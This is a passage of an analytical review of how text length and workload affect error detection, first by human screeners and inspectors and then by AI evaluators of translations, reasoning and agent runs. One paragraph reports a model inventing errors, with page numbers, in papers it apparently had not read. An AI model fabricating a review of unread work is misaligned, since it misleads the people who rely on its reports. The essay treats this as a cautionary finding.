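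Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern at one English centre, reported in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*. Readers called back a larger share of the first ten women whose mammograms they read after a break than of the next ten.

### Up to 200 women without a break

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, which may be too short for attention to fade. But many readers do several batches in a row, and Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's time stamps to join these into sessions. A session ended when a reader recorded no decision for 20 minutes. By the time of this study, the researchers also knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer in the three years after a clear result, so they could estimate the share of cancers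 that readers had found. Some of the cancers diagnosed after a clear result will have grown since the screening, so not all were misses.

The detection rate did not fall significantly over sessions of up to 200 women. Readers called back 4.7% of women at the start of a session and 3.2% at the 200th woman. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference would be 28,400 call-backs. Their average reading time also fell, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. Both the call-back rate and the reading time rose again after a break, most of all after a night's rest.

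Easier cases at the end of each batch do not seem to explain these changes. In half the batches, the two readers worked in opposite directions, so the women one reader saw late were the ones the other saw early, and both readers still sped up and called back fewer women as they went on. The pattern was also the same when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, which makes it less likely that it arose because faster, less cautious readers choose long sessions.

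A rising threshold for calling women back fits these results better than lapses in attention, which should produce more false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start with a threshold so low that raising it slightly mostly avoids call-backs for women with very faint signs, few of whom have cancer.

The result on missed cancers is less precise than "no vigilance decrement" might suggest. The estimated odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five more women in a session, with a 95% interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 women, that is roughly 8% lower odds, with an interval from about 21% lower to 3% higher. The study rules out a collapse in performance but not a modest decline in long sessions.

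A Norwegian study did find a modest decline. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The table compares the two countries. All the Norwegian figures except the reading times are estimates from a statistical model.

| | England, from the 1st to the 200th woman | Norway, from the 10th to the 150th woman |
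|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | No significant change | 88.6% to 85.9% |
| False alarms | Call-backs fell from 4.7% to 3.2% of women | 5.4% to 4.3% of readings |
| Time per woman | 74 to 55 seconds (mean) | 35 to 23 seconds (median) |

Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounts for 17% of the fall in cancers found. They could count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had spotted it, so their detection rates are too high throughout. The reading order was also not randomised, which makes it harder to rule out differences between women. Radiologists found almost twice as many cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three women in a session as they did after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that staff sometimes alerted radiologists to worrying images, and that the radiologists then read those first. They left the first three positions out of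 the model, but if some obvious cancers also came fourth or tenth, the measured detection rate would fall during the session even if the radiologists' performance did not.

The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. In Norway, cancers found per 1,000 readings fell by about a tenth between the 10th and 200th positions, a drop well inside the English study's margin of error. In both countries, the drop in false alarms was clearer and proportionally larger than any drop in cancers found.

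### Shifts, slides and suitcases

Other radiologists read a wider mix of images and work longer hours, and the evidence on them is less reassuring. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 10 trainee radiologists on shifts of more than 10 hours. Senior colleagues later checked the trainees' reports and found major discrepancies in about 2% of those from the last two hours of a shift and about 1% of earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues looked at 2.9 million examinations and found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, on busier ones and towards the end of a shift.

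The link between busy shifts and discrepancies is hard to interpret. More scans mean more discrepancies even at a constant error rate. A busy shift also leaves less time for each scan, so the effect of reviewer load is hard to separate from that of reading speed. Scans that arrive late in a shift may also differ from earlier ones, for instance because more of them are emergencies.

Some regulators limit workload by law. US federal rules allow one person to screen at most 100 cytology slides (samples of cells, such as cervical smears) by eye in 24 hours, and proportionally fewer in a working day of under eight hours. The limit works out at 12.5 slides an hour, so it restricts speed as well as workload. Under British guidance for cervical screening, staff should take a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

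The evidence for these numbers appears weak. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues link the British break rule to laboratory research on vigilance, but they found only four studies of the vigilance decrement in real work. Two concerned radar, one airport baggage and one the Norwegian mammograms, and none concerned cytology. The limits can still be useful, because someone paid by the slide has a reason to rush, and a cap guards against that whether or not attention fades. But citing the figure of 100 as a measured limit of human attention would be a mistake.

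The baggage study compared X-ray screeners who worked for 20 minutes with others who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked. Both groups spotted the same share of the fake weapons that the software inserted into the images. Performance showed some sign of declining over time when bags came through quickly, but little at a slow or medium pace. A heavy workload may therefore do more harm when the reviewer also has to hurry.

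### The last kitchen of the day

Food-safety inspectors appear to get worse during the day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County, Illinois, and Camden County, New Jersey. Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, or about 9% fewer at the fourth than at the first. They also recorded 5.07% fewer violations when the visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time.

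Nobody knows how many violations each kitchen had, so Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same business at different points in the working day, adjusting for time of day, season, type of inspection and the inspector's experience. If kitchens have the same number of violations on average whether the inspector comes first or fourth, a 9% drop in recorded violations means a 9% drop in the share recorded. An inspector who records 70% of violations at the first visit of the day would record about 64% at the fourth.

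The method fails if inspectors save their cleaner kitchens for later. Ibanez and Toffel give two reasons to doubt that this explains the result. Inspectors have little control over their schedules, because they must follow due dates and group nearby businesses, and in a further analysis Ibanez and Toffel found no sign that inspectors put cleaner places last. Still, nobody assigned the order at random, so the evidence is weaker than in the breast screening trial.

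After noticing a violation, an inspector also has to write it up and perhaps argue with an owner who may threaten to appeal. A tired inspector might see the uncovered chicken and let it go. The data can't distinguish this from failing to notice the chicken, although the effect on the restaurant's customers is the same.

The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measures load by the time an inspector has already spent on inspections that day and reaches the same conclusion. Its abstract mentions that inspectors could detect 11% more violations. Ibanez and Toffel explain in the *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* that this figure comes from a scenario that removes the effects of the daily schedule and also doubles inspectors' separate tendency to be stricter after visiting a dirty kitchen, so it isn't the size of the fatigue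 effect.

In the 2017 analysis, each extra violation at one business raised the number recorded at the next by about 1.5%. A run of clean kitchens would then make inspectors less strict, much as people in laboratory searches miss more targets when targets are rare. So the effect of a heavy day may depend partly on what the reviewer has already found that day.

### Why experts and laboratory volunteers may differ

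Unlike the volunteers in the classic vigilance experiments, mammogram readers can look at each image for as long as they need and take breaks when they want. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think both protect against the vigilance decrement. They also point out that a radiologist knows a missed cancer could kill someone, while a volunteer has much less at stake.

Training probably helps too. Readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and experts can often tell within a quarter of a second that something in an image looks wrong. A reader who gets most of the information from the first glance may lose little accuracy if the remaining search is cut from 70 seconds to 50. A newcomer who has to search the image piece by piece would lose more.

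Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because food inspectors are experts too. Reporting a problem is more trouble for them than for mammogram readers, who pass the decision on a flagged image to colleagues. An inspector who flags a dirty fridge has to deal with its owner and may get home late. Code review is similar, since the reviewer often has to argue with the author about a defect and then check the repair. Code reviewers might therefore report fewer defects late in the day even if they notice as many, though none of these studies tested that.

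### Load without length

None of these results on load shows what happens when a single item gets longer. A reader who goes through 200 women's mammograms makes 200 independent decisions and can forget each case once it is done. In a 200-page patient record, however, a drug allergy on page 5 may be the only reason that a prescription on page 150 is an error. Readers could have no trouble with long sessions of mammograms and still miss such errors.

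The inference also fails in the other direction. Inspectors recorded fewer violations in the fourth kitchen of the day, but this doesn't mean they would record a smaller share of the violations in a very large kitchen at the start of the day. Ibanez and Toffel's data include the length of each visit, and inspectors recorded more violations on longer visits. This is weak evidence about the effect of kitchen size, because a dirty kitchen takes longer to inspect and write up.

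The remedies differ as well. If load is the problem, a hospital can give its auditors more breaks or fewer charts a day. Neither will help an auditor who has 20 minutes to read a 400-page record, even if it is the first chart of the day.

A hospital could test both effects at once with records that contain a known drug error. Some auditors would get only the three days around the error, and others would get the whole three-week stay. The records would come in shuffled order, with reading time proportional to their length.

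## Tests of AI evaluators in which length is varied

An AI evaluator that starts afresh each time can judge the same text repeatedly without remembering it or getting tired. Researchers can therefore vary the length of the text while keeping almost everything else the same, which is much harder with a hospital's auditors.

### The same translations in longer pieces

Domhan and Zhu's test comes closest to this ideal. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and GPT-4o judged the same translations as segments of one or a few sentences (103 tokens on average), as documents (507) and as groups of five documents (2,713). If length had no effect on an evaluator, it would report the same total number of errors each time, but all three models reported fewer errors when the pieces were longer. The translations were from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese, and people had already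 marked the errors in them.

The final version of the study adds three models with downloadable weights. For two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, it gives the running time and the number of errors reported per second. Their product is the approximate total number of errors reported.

| | One document at a time | Five documents at a time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: errors reported per document | 5.5 | 2.7 |
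| DeepSeek-V3: errors reported per input | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3: ranking accuracy | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B: errors reported per document | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B: errors reported per input | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B: ranking accuracy | 72.1% | 72.6% |

With five documents at a time, DeepSeek-V3 reported half as many errors per document, and Qwen2.5-32B reported about a third as many.

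Domhan and Zhu also measured how accurately the models ranked the competing systems that produced the translations. They added up the penalties for each system's errors and checked how often a model put two systems in the same order as the human annotators did. Guessing would match the annotators about half the time. Accuracy fell with length for Haiku and GPT-4o but not for Sonnet. In the table, DeepSeek-V3 lost nine points and Qwen2.5-32B lost none, although Qwen's error count fell further. A model that overlooks two-thirds of every system's errors can still rank the systems correctly, so stable ranking accuracy is poor evidence that an evaluator catches the errors in long work.

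The error counts include false alarms, so they aren't detection rates. Some of the lost reports probably described real errors. When the models saw a whole long document but judged one sentence at a time, they reported more errors, and their reports overlapped more with the errors people had marked. Others may have had little value. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human annotations listed fewer errors in short texts than the ordinary version and still ranked the systems well. The detection rate may therefore have fallen by less than the number of reports.

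A strict cap on the number of errors listed can't explain the drop, because DeepSeek-V3's lists grew from about 5 errors to 13 when the input grew fivefold. A looser tendency to produce short lists could explain it, like the one that kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists for whole documents to about 300 tokens instead of 1,000. The fine-tuned GPT-4o, which had been trained on error lists for texts of all three lengths, gave a much steadier count.

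Other results fit this explanation less well. Showing the models five worked examples of roughly the right length hardly helped. Domhan and Zhu also dropped the requirement to explain each error, which shortens every entry. GPT-4o's ranking accuracy then fell even more steeply with length. If GPT-4o had only been keeping its answers short, shorter entries should have left room to list more errors.

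The study did not specifically test detection of errors that span a document, such as a term translated in two different ways. The code review experiments with people suggest that, as documents get longer, detection of these errors could fall more than detection of the local errors that make up most of the answer key.

### Longer text without errors

Length could also affect false alarms. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) treated professional translations from English into ten languages as free of errors. Six automatic evaluators scored the first segment of each document, then the first two together, and so on up to five. On the study's 100-point scale, a minor error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20.

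All six evaluators scored five segments lower than one segment in every language. Depending on the language, the score dropped by 1.8 to 8.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 to 9.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.4 to 13.5 for Qwen3-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only slightly less affected than Llama-3.1-8B, although it is a far more capable model.

Zhang and colleagues call this a bias against length. A constant rate of false alarms would have the same effect on evaluators that list errors and add up the penalties. The drop in Gemini's scores amounts to one false minor error for every two to nine extra segments, and Gemini could have been making false alarms at that rate from the first segment on. Either way, a total-penalty score makes long correct work look worse than short correct work. If a developer keeps only the translations that score above some threshold, good long ones will be rejected more often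 than good short ones.

This result is compatible with the finding that models report fewer errors per document in longer inputs. DeepSeek-V3's lists also got longer in total, but they grew more slowly than the text.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of words but not the content. They collected 1,759 pairs of translations of the same text, one shorter and one longer, which two professional annotators had judged equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B showed almost no preference on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer version, choosing the shorter one about 41% of the time. So an evaluator may mark down a text for covering more material and still reward wordiness. A developer who corrects for only one of these biases could make the other worse.

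### One false sentence in a long answer

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) varied both the length of an answer and the position of a statement inserted into it. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers to 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each answer that differed only in the inserted statement, which was false or harmful in one copy and correct or harmless in the other. The evaluator succeeded if it preferred the good copy. There were 7,200 pairs, half about facts and half about safety.

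The researchers inserted one statement for every 1,000 tokens, which they describe as a constant density. If an 8,000-token answer contained all eight errors at once, the test would get easier with length, because an evaluator that notices each error 30% of the time would notice at least one of eight 94% of the time. The number of pairs suggests that each pair had only one error. With 100 requests, eight lengths and two kinds of error, putting all the errors in one copy would give 1,600 pairs, while making a separate pair for each error gives 100 × 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 7,200. If so, the shortest answers had one error in 1,000 tokens and the longest had one in 8,000.

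GPT-4o did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It also did worse when the error was in the middle than near the beginning or end. GPT-4o only had to judge which copy was better, so a habit of writing short error lists can't explain the decline. It must have had more trouble noticing the error, or giving it enough weight, in longer answers. This is better evidence of a reading problem than the falling error counts in the translation study.

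The other model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, is a reward model that outputs only a score. Its accuracy held up much better as answers got longer, but it did best on errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the two texts in each training pair begin with the same request and differ only later.

The score-only model's good result on long answers is less useful than it sounds, because the model passes even if it gives the good copy 3.141 and the bad copy 3.140. In practice, nobody has a corrected copy of the answer to compare, and a difference of a thousandth of a point would not alert anyone to an error. GPT-4o's judgments are coarser. In the main part of the benchmark, it picked the best answer 61% of the time when it saw the candidates together but only 41% when it scored them one by one. It did worse with separate scores because models that write out a score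 often give different answers the same score, and a tie counted as a failure.

Both models did relatively well at the end of an answer, where people in the code review experiment with swapped files did worse. If this pattern is general, a person and a model reading the same long document would each catch some errors the other missed. But the evidence comes from two models from 2024 and one experiment on people, and the tasks were very different.

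Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on answers of different lengths. Models that give only a score did about equally well whatever the length of the training answers, while models that write out their judgment tended to do better after training on longer ones. Some of GPT-4o's trouble with long answers may therefore come from too little training on judging them.

### Long background, short answer

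*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark with a similar name, Long-RewardBench, but in this one the background material is long. A model might get a long report, a question about it and two answers, and have to choose the better one. The answers don't get longer with the report, so the test is closer to reviewing a small change to a large program than to reviewing a large change.

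In their first test, the researchers gave artificial reasoning problems and questions about a single document to four models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B. There were 150 items for each range of lengths. Most of the models did well when the background was under 1,000 tokens, and Skywork-Critic got nearly every document question right. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the 50% that guessing would give.

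Some scores were lower than guessing would produce. Llama-3.3-70B got 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens, where random guessing would have got about half right. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs, models often failed to answer in the required format. Returning an unusable answer is a different failure from reading the report and picking the wrong answer, and it is easier to notice.

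Results vary much more between models on the wider benchmark, which adds tasks such as summaries, code and safety. The table shows the models' accuracy in choosing between two answers.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 16.8% | 0.8% |
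| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on long material | 60.3% | 53.3% | 87.0% |

Llama-3.3-70B was well above chance at 4,000 tokens here, so its collapse at that length in the first test depended on the task. Con-J-Qwen2-7B can take in only 32,000 tokens, which probably explains its score at 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did better with the longest background than with the shortest, but the mix of tasks also changes with length. Safety items, on which Gemini scored only 38%, make up almost a quarter of the benchmark at 4,000 tokens and none of it at 128,000.

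The claim that reward models fall to chance by 4,000 tokens is therefore too broad. It is based on four models and two tasks, and formatting failures account for some of the drop. The last row also suggests that training can fix much of the weakness, since it raised the same small model's accuracy at the greatest length from well below chance to 87%.

### Two tests that measure something else

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) appears to show that longer inputs make AI code review worse. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests under three conditions, and Kumar compared their reports with human reviewers' comments. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The first condition provided the code change and a short summary, the second added some of the surrounding code, and the third added outlines of the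 tests. All eight models scored lower in the third condition than in the first. Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.190, 0.135 and 0.122 in the three conditions.

Kumar attributes this to diluted attention, but the three inputs were similar in length, at about 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 tokens. In the earlier example of dilution, where one relevant token scores 7 points above the rest, its share of attention would fall from 35% among 2,000 tokens to 33% among 2,200. Over the same step, Sonnet's score on issues that depend on the surrounding code fell by more than half. Kumar concedes that length alone can't explain the decline and argues that the models struggled to tell changed code from unchanged code. That is plausible, but it concerns the kind of material he added rather than the amount. The decline also wasn't steady, since both Mistral models improved slightly at the last step, when the input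 grew most.

Cuts elsewhere in the input could also explain the lower score. The budget for the surrounding code was 400 to 800 tokens, yet the second input was only 200 tokens longer than the first. Unless much of that budget went unused, something else must have been shortened to make room, perhaps the code change itself. The score also combines detection with precision and deducts points for false alarms, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more missed errors.

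Kumar reports that the best model found only 31% of the issues that people had raised, but this figure calls for the same caution. The models received at most four files and 800 to 1,200 tokens of each change, while the median change in the full collection touched six files, so they could not have found some of the issues. The models were also instructed to report four to six issues per change, which limits the detection rate wherever people had raised many more. In the OpenAI study described earlier, GPT-5 caught more critical issues when it had the whole repository and could run code, so extra material doesn't always hurt.

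Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) report a much larger drop in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain") in each of 150 academic papers, then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of them. It found 3 of 6 errors when given one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in two small batches and 4 of 144 in six larger batches.

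The small batches contained three and seven papers, and the larger ones contained eight. Gemini found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven, so adding one more paper is unlikely to have made it miss almost everything. The researchers had given it web addresses instead of the papers' text, and they acknowledge that it may have failed to fetch the papers. In the larger batches it reported errors that were not in any of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers for them. It had presumably inferred from the instructions what kind of error to expect.

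Even if fetching had worked, the experiment would not have tested the effect of a paper's length, because adding papers to a batch increases the evaluator's load without making any one paper longer. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a model may invent a review of work it hasn't read. Automatically searching each paper for the errors quoted in its review would have exposed these inventions.

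### Natural lengths and newer models

Other studies compare documents that already differ in length. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests error detection in financial documents. F1, which combines precision and detection rate, was 58% to 60% on two kinds of short research report but 10% to 17% on the longest documents, which were company bylaws and the prospectuses for shares and bonds. Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o all did much worse on the longer kinds. But a bond prospectus differs from a research report in much more than length, and a two-page extract from one could be just as difficult to check as the whole prospectus.

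The broadest evidence on newer models comes from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They collected six sets of long outputs, averaging about 9,200 tokens, together with expert judgments of them. They then divided each set by length into four equal-sized groups and measured how often Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 agreed with the experts in each group.

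| Kind of output | Agreement as outputs get longer |
|---|---|
| Research reports in Chinese and English | Generally falls |
| Surveys of scientific literature | Generally falls |
| Reasoning that ends in a checkable answer | Generally falls |
| Research reports in Chinese only | Highest in the second-shortest group |
| Creative writing | No decline; rises for some models |
| Medical reviews | No consistent pattern |

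Comparing groups within each set keeps the kind of output the same, which the financial benchmark doesn't do, but difficulty can still vary. Models tend to write longer reasoning on harder problems, and a judge is more likely to make mistakes on those problems whatever the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the reasoning correctly 60% of the time without a reference answer and 89% of the time with one, so many of its mistakes must have come from not knowing the right answer. The survey results rest on only 41 topics, with about 60 comparisons in each length group, so a modest trend in them could be partly due to chance.

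In one case, someone asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and covered simulation in general, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues think the model scored the answer highly for its broad coverage, even though it didn't really answer the question. Such an omission is easy to overlook in a long text because no single sentence is wrong.

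These results show that agreement with experts still falls with length on some tasks for models released in 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1. They don't show whether the effect has shrunk or now starts at greater lengths, because Chen and colleagues did not run the same length analysis on older models. The controlled tests on translations and inserted errors all used models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind the best current ones. Repeating Domhan and Zhu's test on a current model would be a fairly easy way to find out, since the translations and human annotations are public.

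## AI evaluators on long reasoning, agent trajectories and documents

In the controlled tests, evaluators judged work of up to about 8,000 tokens. Real agent runs can be far longer, and realistic ones are hard to produce at a chosen length. Most researchers therefore collect AI output of whatever length the task needed, have people label the errors, and compare how well evaluators do on short and long items.

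The errors in such collections are real, but length is confounded with problem difficulty, task type and the number of errors.

### Long written reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 pieces of written reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They cover mathematics, programming, science and general logic, and run from 180 to 13,246 tokens. GPT-4 divided each piece into sections, 16 on average, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections that contained errors. Critic models had to identify every faulty section. Process reward models scored each section, and the researchers counted an unusually low score as a reported error.

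| Evaluator | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | 57% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 33% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 28% | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 30% | 35% | 29% |
| Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B (process reward model) | 2% | 2% | 2% |

GPT-4-turbo-128k had the best F1, at 40.8%. The researchers averaged F1 over the items, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. Critic models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, did much worse on reasoning of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on reasoning of 1,000 to 3,000. The performance of process reward models varied less with length but was worse overall. The paper's explanation is that they judge one section at a time, while a critic model reads the whole text at once.

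Part of the critics' decline could come from the way F1 is calculated. If faulty sections are a smaller share of longer pieces, F1 falls even when the evaluator is just as good at judging each section. Suppose an evaluator finds 60% of faulty sections and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, whatever the length. In a piece with five sections, one of them faulty, it makes 0.6 correct reports and 0.4 false ones on average, so its precision is 60%. In a piece with 30 sections, two of them faulty, it makes 1.2 correct reports and 2.8 false ones, so its precision is 30%. F1 drops from about 60% to 40%.

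The same arithmetic applies to process reward models, so their steady scores across lengths are some evidence that length itself hurt the critics' performance. But four of the six process reward models scored about 12% or less overall, so their scores could not have fallen much.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when evaluating its own reasoning than when evaluating other models' reasoning. If its solutions were among the longest in the set, some of its apparent difficulty with length would actually be difficulty evaluating its own work.

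Most evaluators were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A wrong sum is visible in one line, but recognising a poor strategy may require considering the whole solution. Code reviewers had similar difficulty with delocalized defects in large changes. The AI evaluators all date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

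### Which step ruined the run?

A failed agent run may contain many small mistakes, and the evaluator's task is usually to find the one that caused the failure, which is what developers mostly want to know. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, and three experts agreed on the decisive error in each. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and lasted up to 130 steps.

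Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided the 58 longer runs into five groups, from 5–17 steps to 93–130, and asked GPT-4o to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. They gave it the whole record at once, gave it one step at a time, or repeatedly halved the record. With all three methods, accuracy fell as runs got longer, and it fell more for the step than for the agent. In the longest group, GPT-4o almost never named the right step. Each group has only about a dozen runs, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

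Some of this decline comes from the measure itself, because a longer run has more steps to choose from. A judge who picks a step at random is right 10% of the time in a 10-step run and 1% of the time in a 100-step run. The chance of guessing the right agent depends on the size of the team, not the length of the run, so accuracy on agents should fall less as runs get longer, even for a judge who is equally good at identifying agents and steps.

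How much 1/n matters depends on what the judge does when it isn't sure. Suppose it truly recognises the decisive step in a fraction q of runs and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is then

q + (1 − q)/n.

Alternatively, suppose the evaluator can always tell which tenth of the run contains the decisive step, but has to guess within that tenth. Its accuracy is then 10/n for runs of ten steps or more. The table compares accuracy under the two assumptions, with q = 0.2.

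| Steps in the run | Pure guess | Recognises the step in 20% of runs, otherwise guesses | Finds the right tenth, then guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 20% | 5% |

If a judge either recognises the step or guesses, the built-in decline in accuracy is almost over by 50 steps, so guessing can't explain a decline that continues well beyond that. If a judge can only narrow the search to part of the run, its accuracy halves each time the run doubles in length, even though it understands long runs as well as short ones.

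On the 58 longer runs, GPT-4o named the right step 3.5% of the time when given the whole record but not the correct answer to the task. A random guess would be right 4.2% of the time. GPT-4o was far better at naming the agent, with 53% against 12% for guessing. It also came within five steps of the decisive error in 43% of runs. In a run of 11 steps, however, most random guesses would land that close, and they would do so in roughly a third of all the runs if the five groups are about equal in size.

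### Six judges from 2026

Rahman and colleagues tested newer judges on Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 runs drawn from their larger collection of agent trajectories. The runs come from software engineering, computer use (tasks in a Linux terminal) and science (analysis of biological data). The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B. Each had to decide whether a run contained a mistake and, if so, identify the first one.

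The table adds two measures calculated from their results: the F1 score of a judge that calls every run a failure, and the share of sound runs that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged.

| | Science | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of failed runs (steps) | 9.5 | 23 | 24 |
| Share of runs that had failed | 37% | 51% | 75% |
| First mistake named exactly, best judge | 63.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |
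| Failed or not: best F1 | 80% | 70% | 88% |
| Failed or not: F1 from flagging every run | 54% | 68% | 86% |
| Failed runs that GPT-5.5 flagged | 79% | 82% | 98% |
| Sound runs that GPT-5.5 flagged | 11% | 55% | 80% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding the first mistake in software runs, and GPT-5.5 was best in the other two fields. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score, 7.2% on software. The judges were often close to the right step. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 22% of the failed software runs and came within three steps in 49%.

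Exact accuracy depends on length because the chance level is 1/n for a run of length n, though Rahman and colleagues describe it as independent of length. They take the drop from 63% on short science runs to 27% on software as a sign that mistakes are harder to locate in long runs. But at the median lengths, a guess would be right about 11% of the time in science and 4% in the other two fields. In all three, the best judge scored six to eight times the chance level, which is roughly what we'd expect from a judge who can narrow the search to the same fraction of any run.

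GPT-5.5's misses were larger in software than in science, even in proportion to the length of the run. When it judged failed science runs, it was off by 1.5 steps on average, or 13% of the average run. In software, it was off by 6.9 steps, or 25%. Length may not explain this difference, because science differs from software in many other ways. The science figures also rest on only 38 failed runs, half of which went wrong within the first few steps.

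Comparing shorter and longer runs within each field would help show whether judges do worse on longer ones. Rahman and colleagues report that judges were off by the most steps on the longest runs in every field, but the paper has a placeholder where the chart should be. Larger misses alone wouldn't show that judges do worse on longer runs, because even random guesses are off by more steps when a run is longer.

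### Deciding only whether a run failed

The judges' F1 scores were much higher when they only had to say whether a run had failed, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than finding the mistake. They also argue that detecting failures doesn't get harder as runs get longer, because judges did much better on computer-use runs than on software runs of about the same length.

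The best judge's F1 on software was only two points higher than a judge would get by flagging everything, and on computer use it was only two or three points higher. Computer use looks easy mainly because three-quarters of the runs had failed. GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of those failed runs, but also about 80% of the sound ones.

GPT-5.5 was best at separating failed runs from sound ones on the short science runs. The percentage of failed runs it flagged exceeded the percentage of sound runs it flagged by 68 points in science, 27 in software and 18 in computer use. Claude Opus 4.6 also did best on science, where it flagged 58% of failed runs and no sound ones, but it did better on computer use than on software. These results are consistent with longer runs being harder to judge even with a yes-or-no question, but they don't prove it because length and field vary together. They do weaken the claim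 that only locating the mistake gets harder.

The yes-or-no question may be affected less, because mistakes in these runs come in clusters. In software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use runs, the figures were 5% and 58%. A long failed run can therefore give a judge many chances to notice that something is wrong. The last step is a poor guide, though, because it looked correct in 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs.

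Clustered mistakes also make the first one harder to pick out. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) marked every mistake in 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 per run, with more in longer runs. Agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes that weren't decisive. Even a judge who spotted every mistake, if they then picked one at random, would name the decisive one only about 13% of the time, and their score would fall as runs got longer.

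Judges can also lose points for reporting a real mistake that comes after the first one. In about 43% of the runs that failed their task, Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake, because the failure built up gradually. A test based on first mistakes can't measure whether judges would notice such a failure.

### Similar lengths, very different scores

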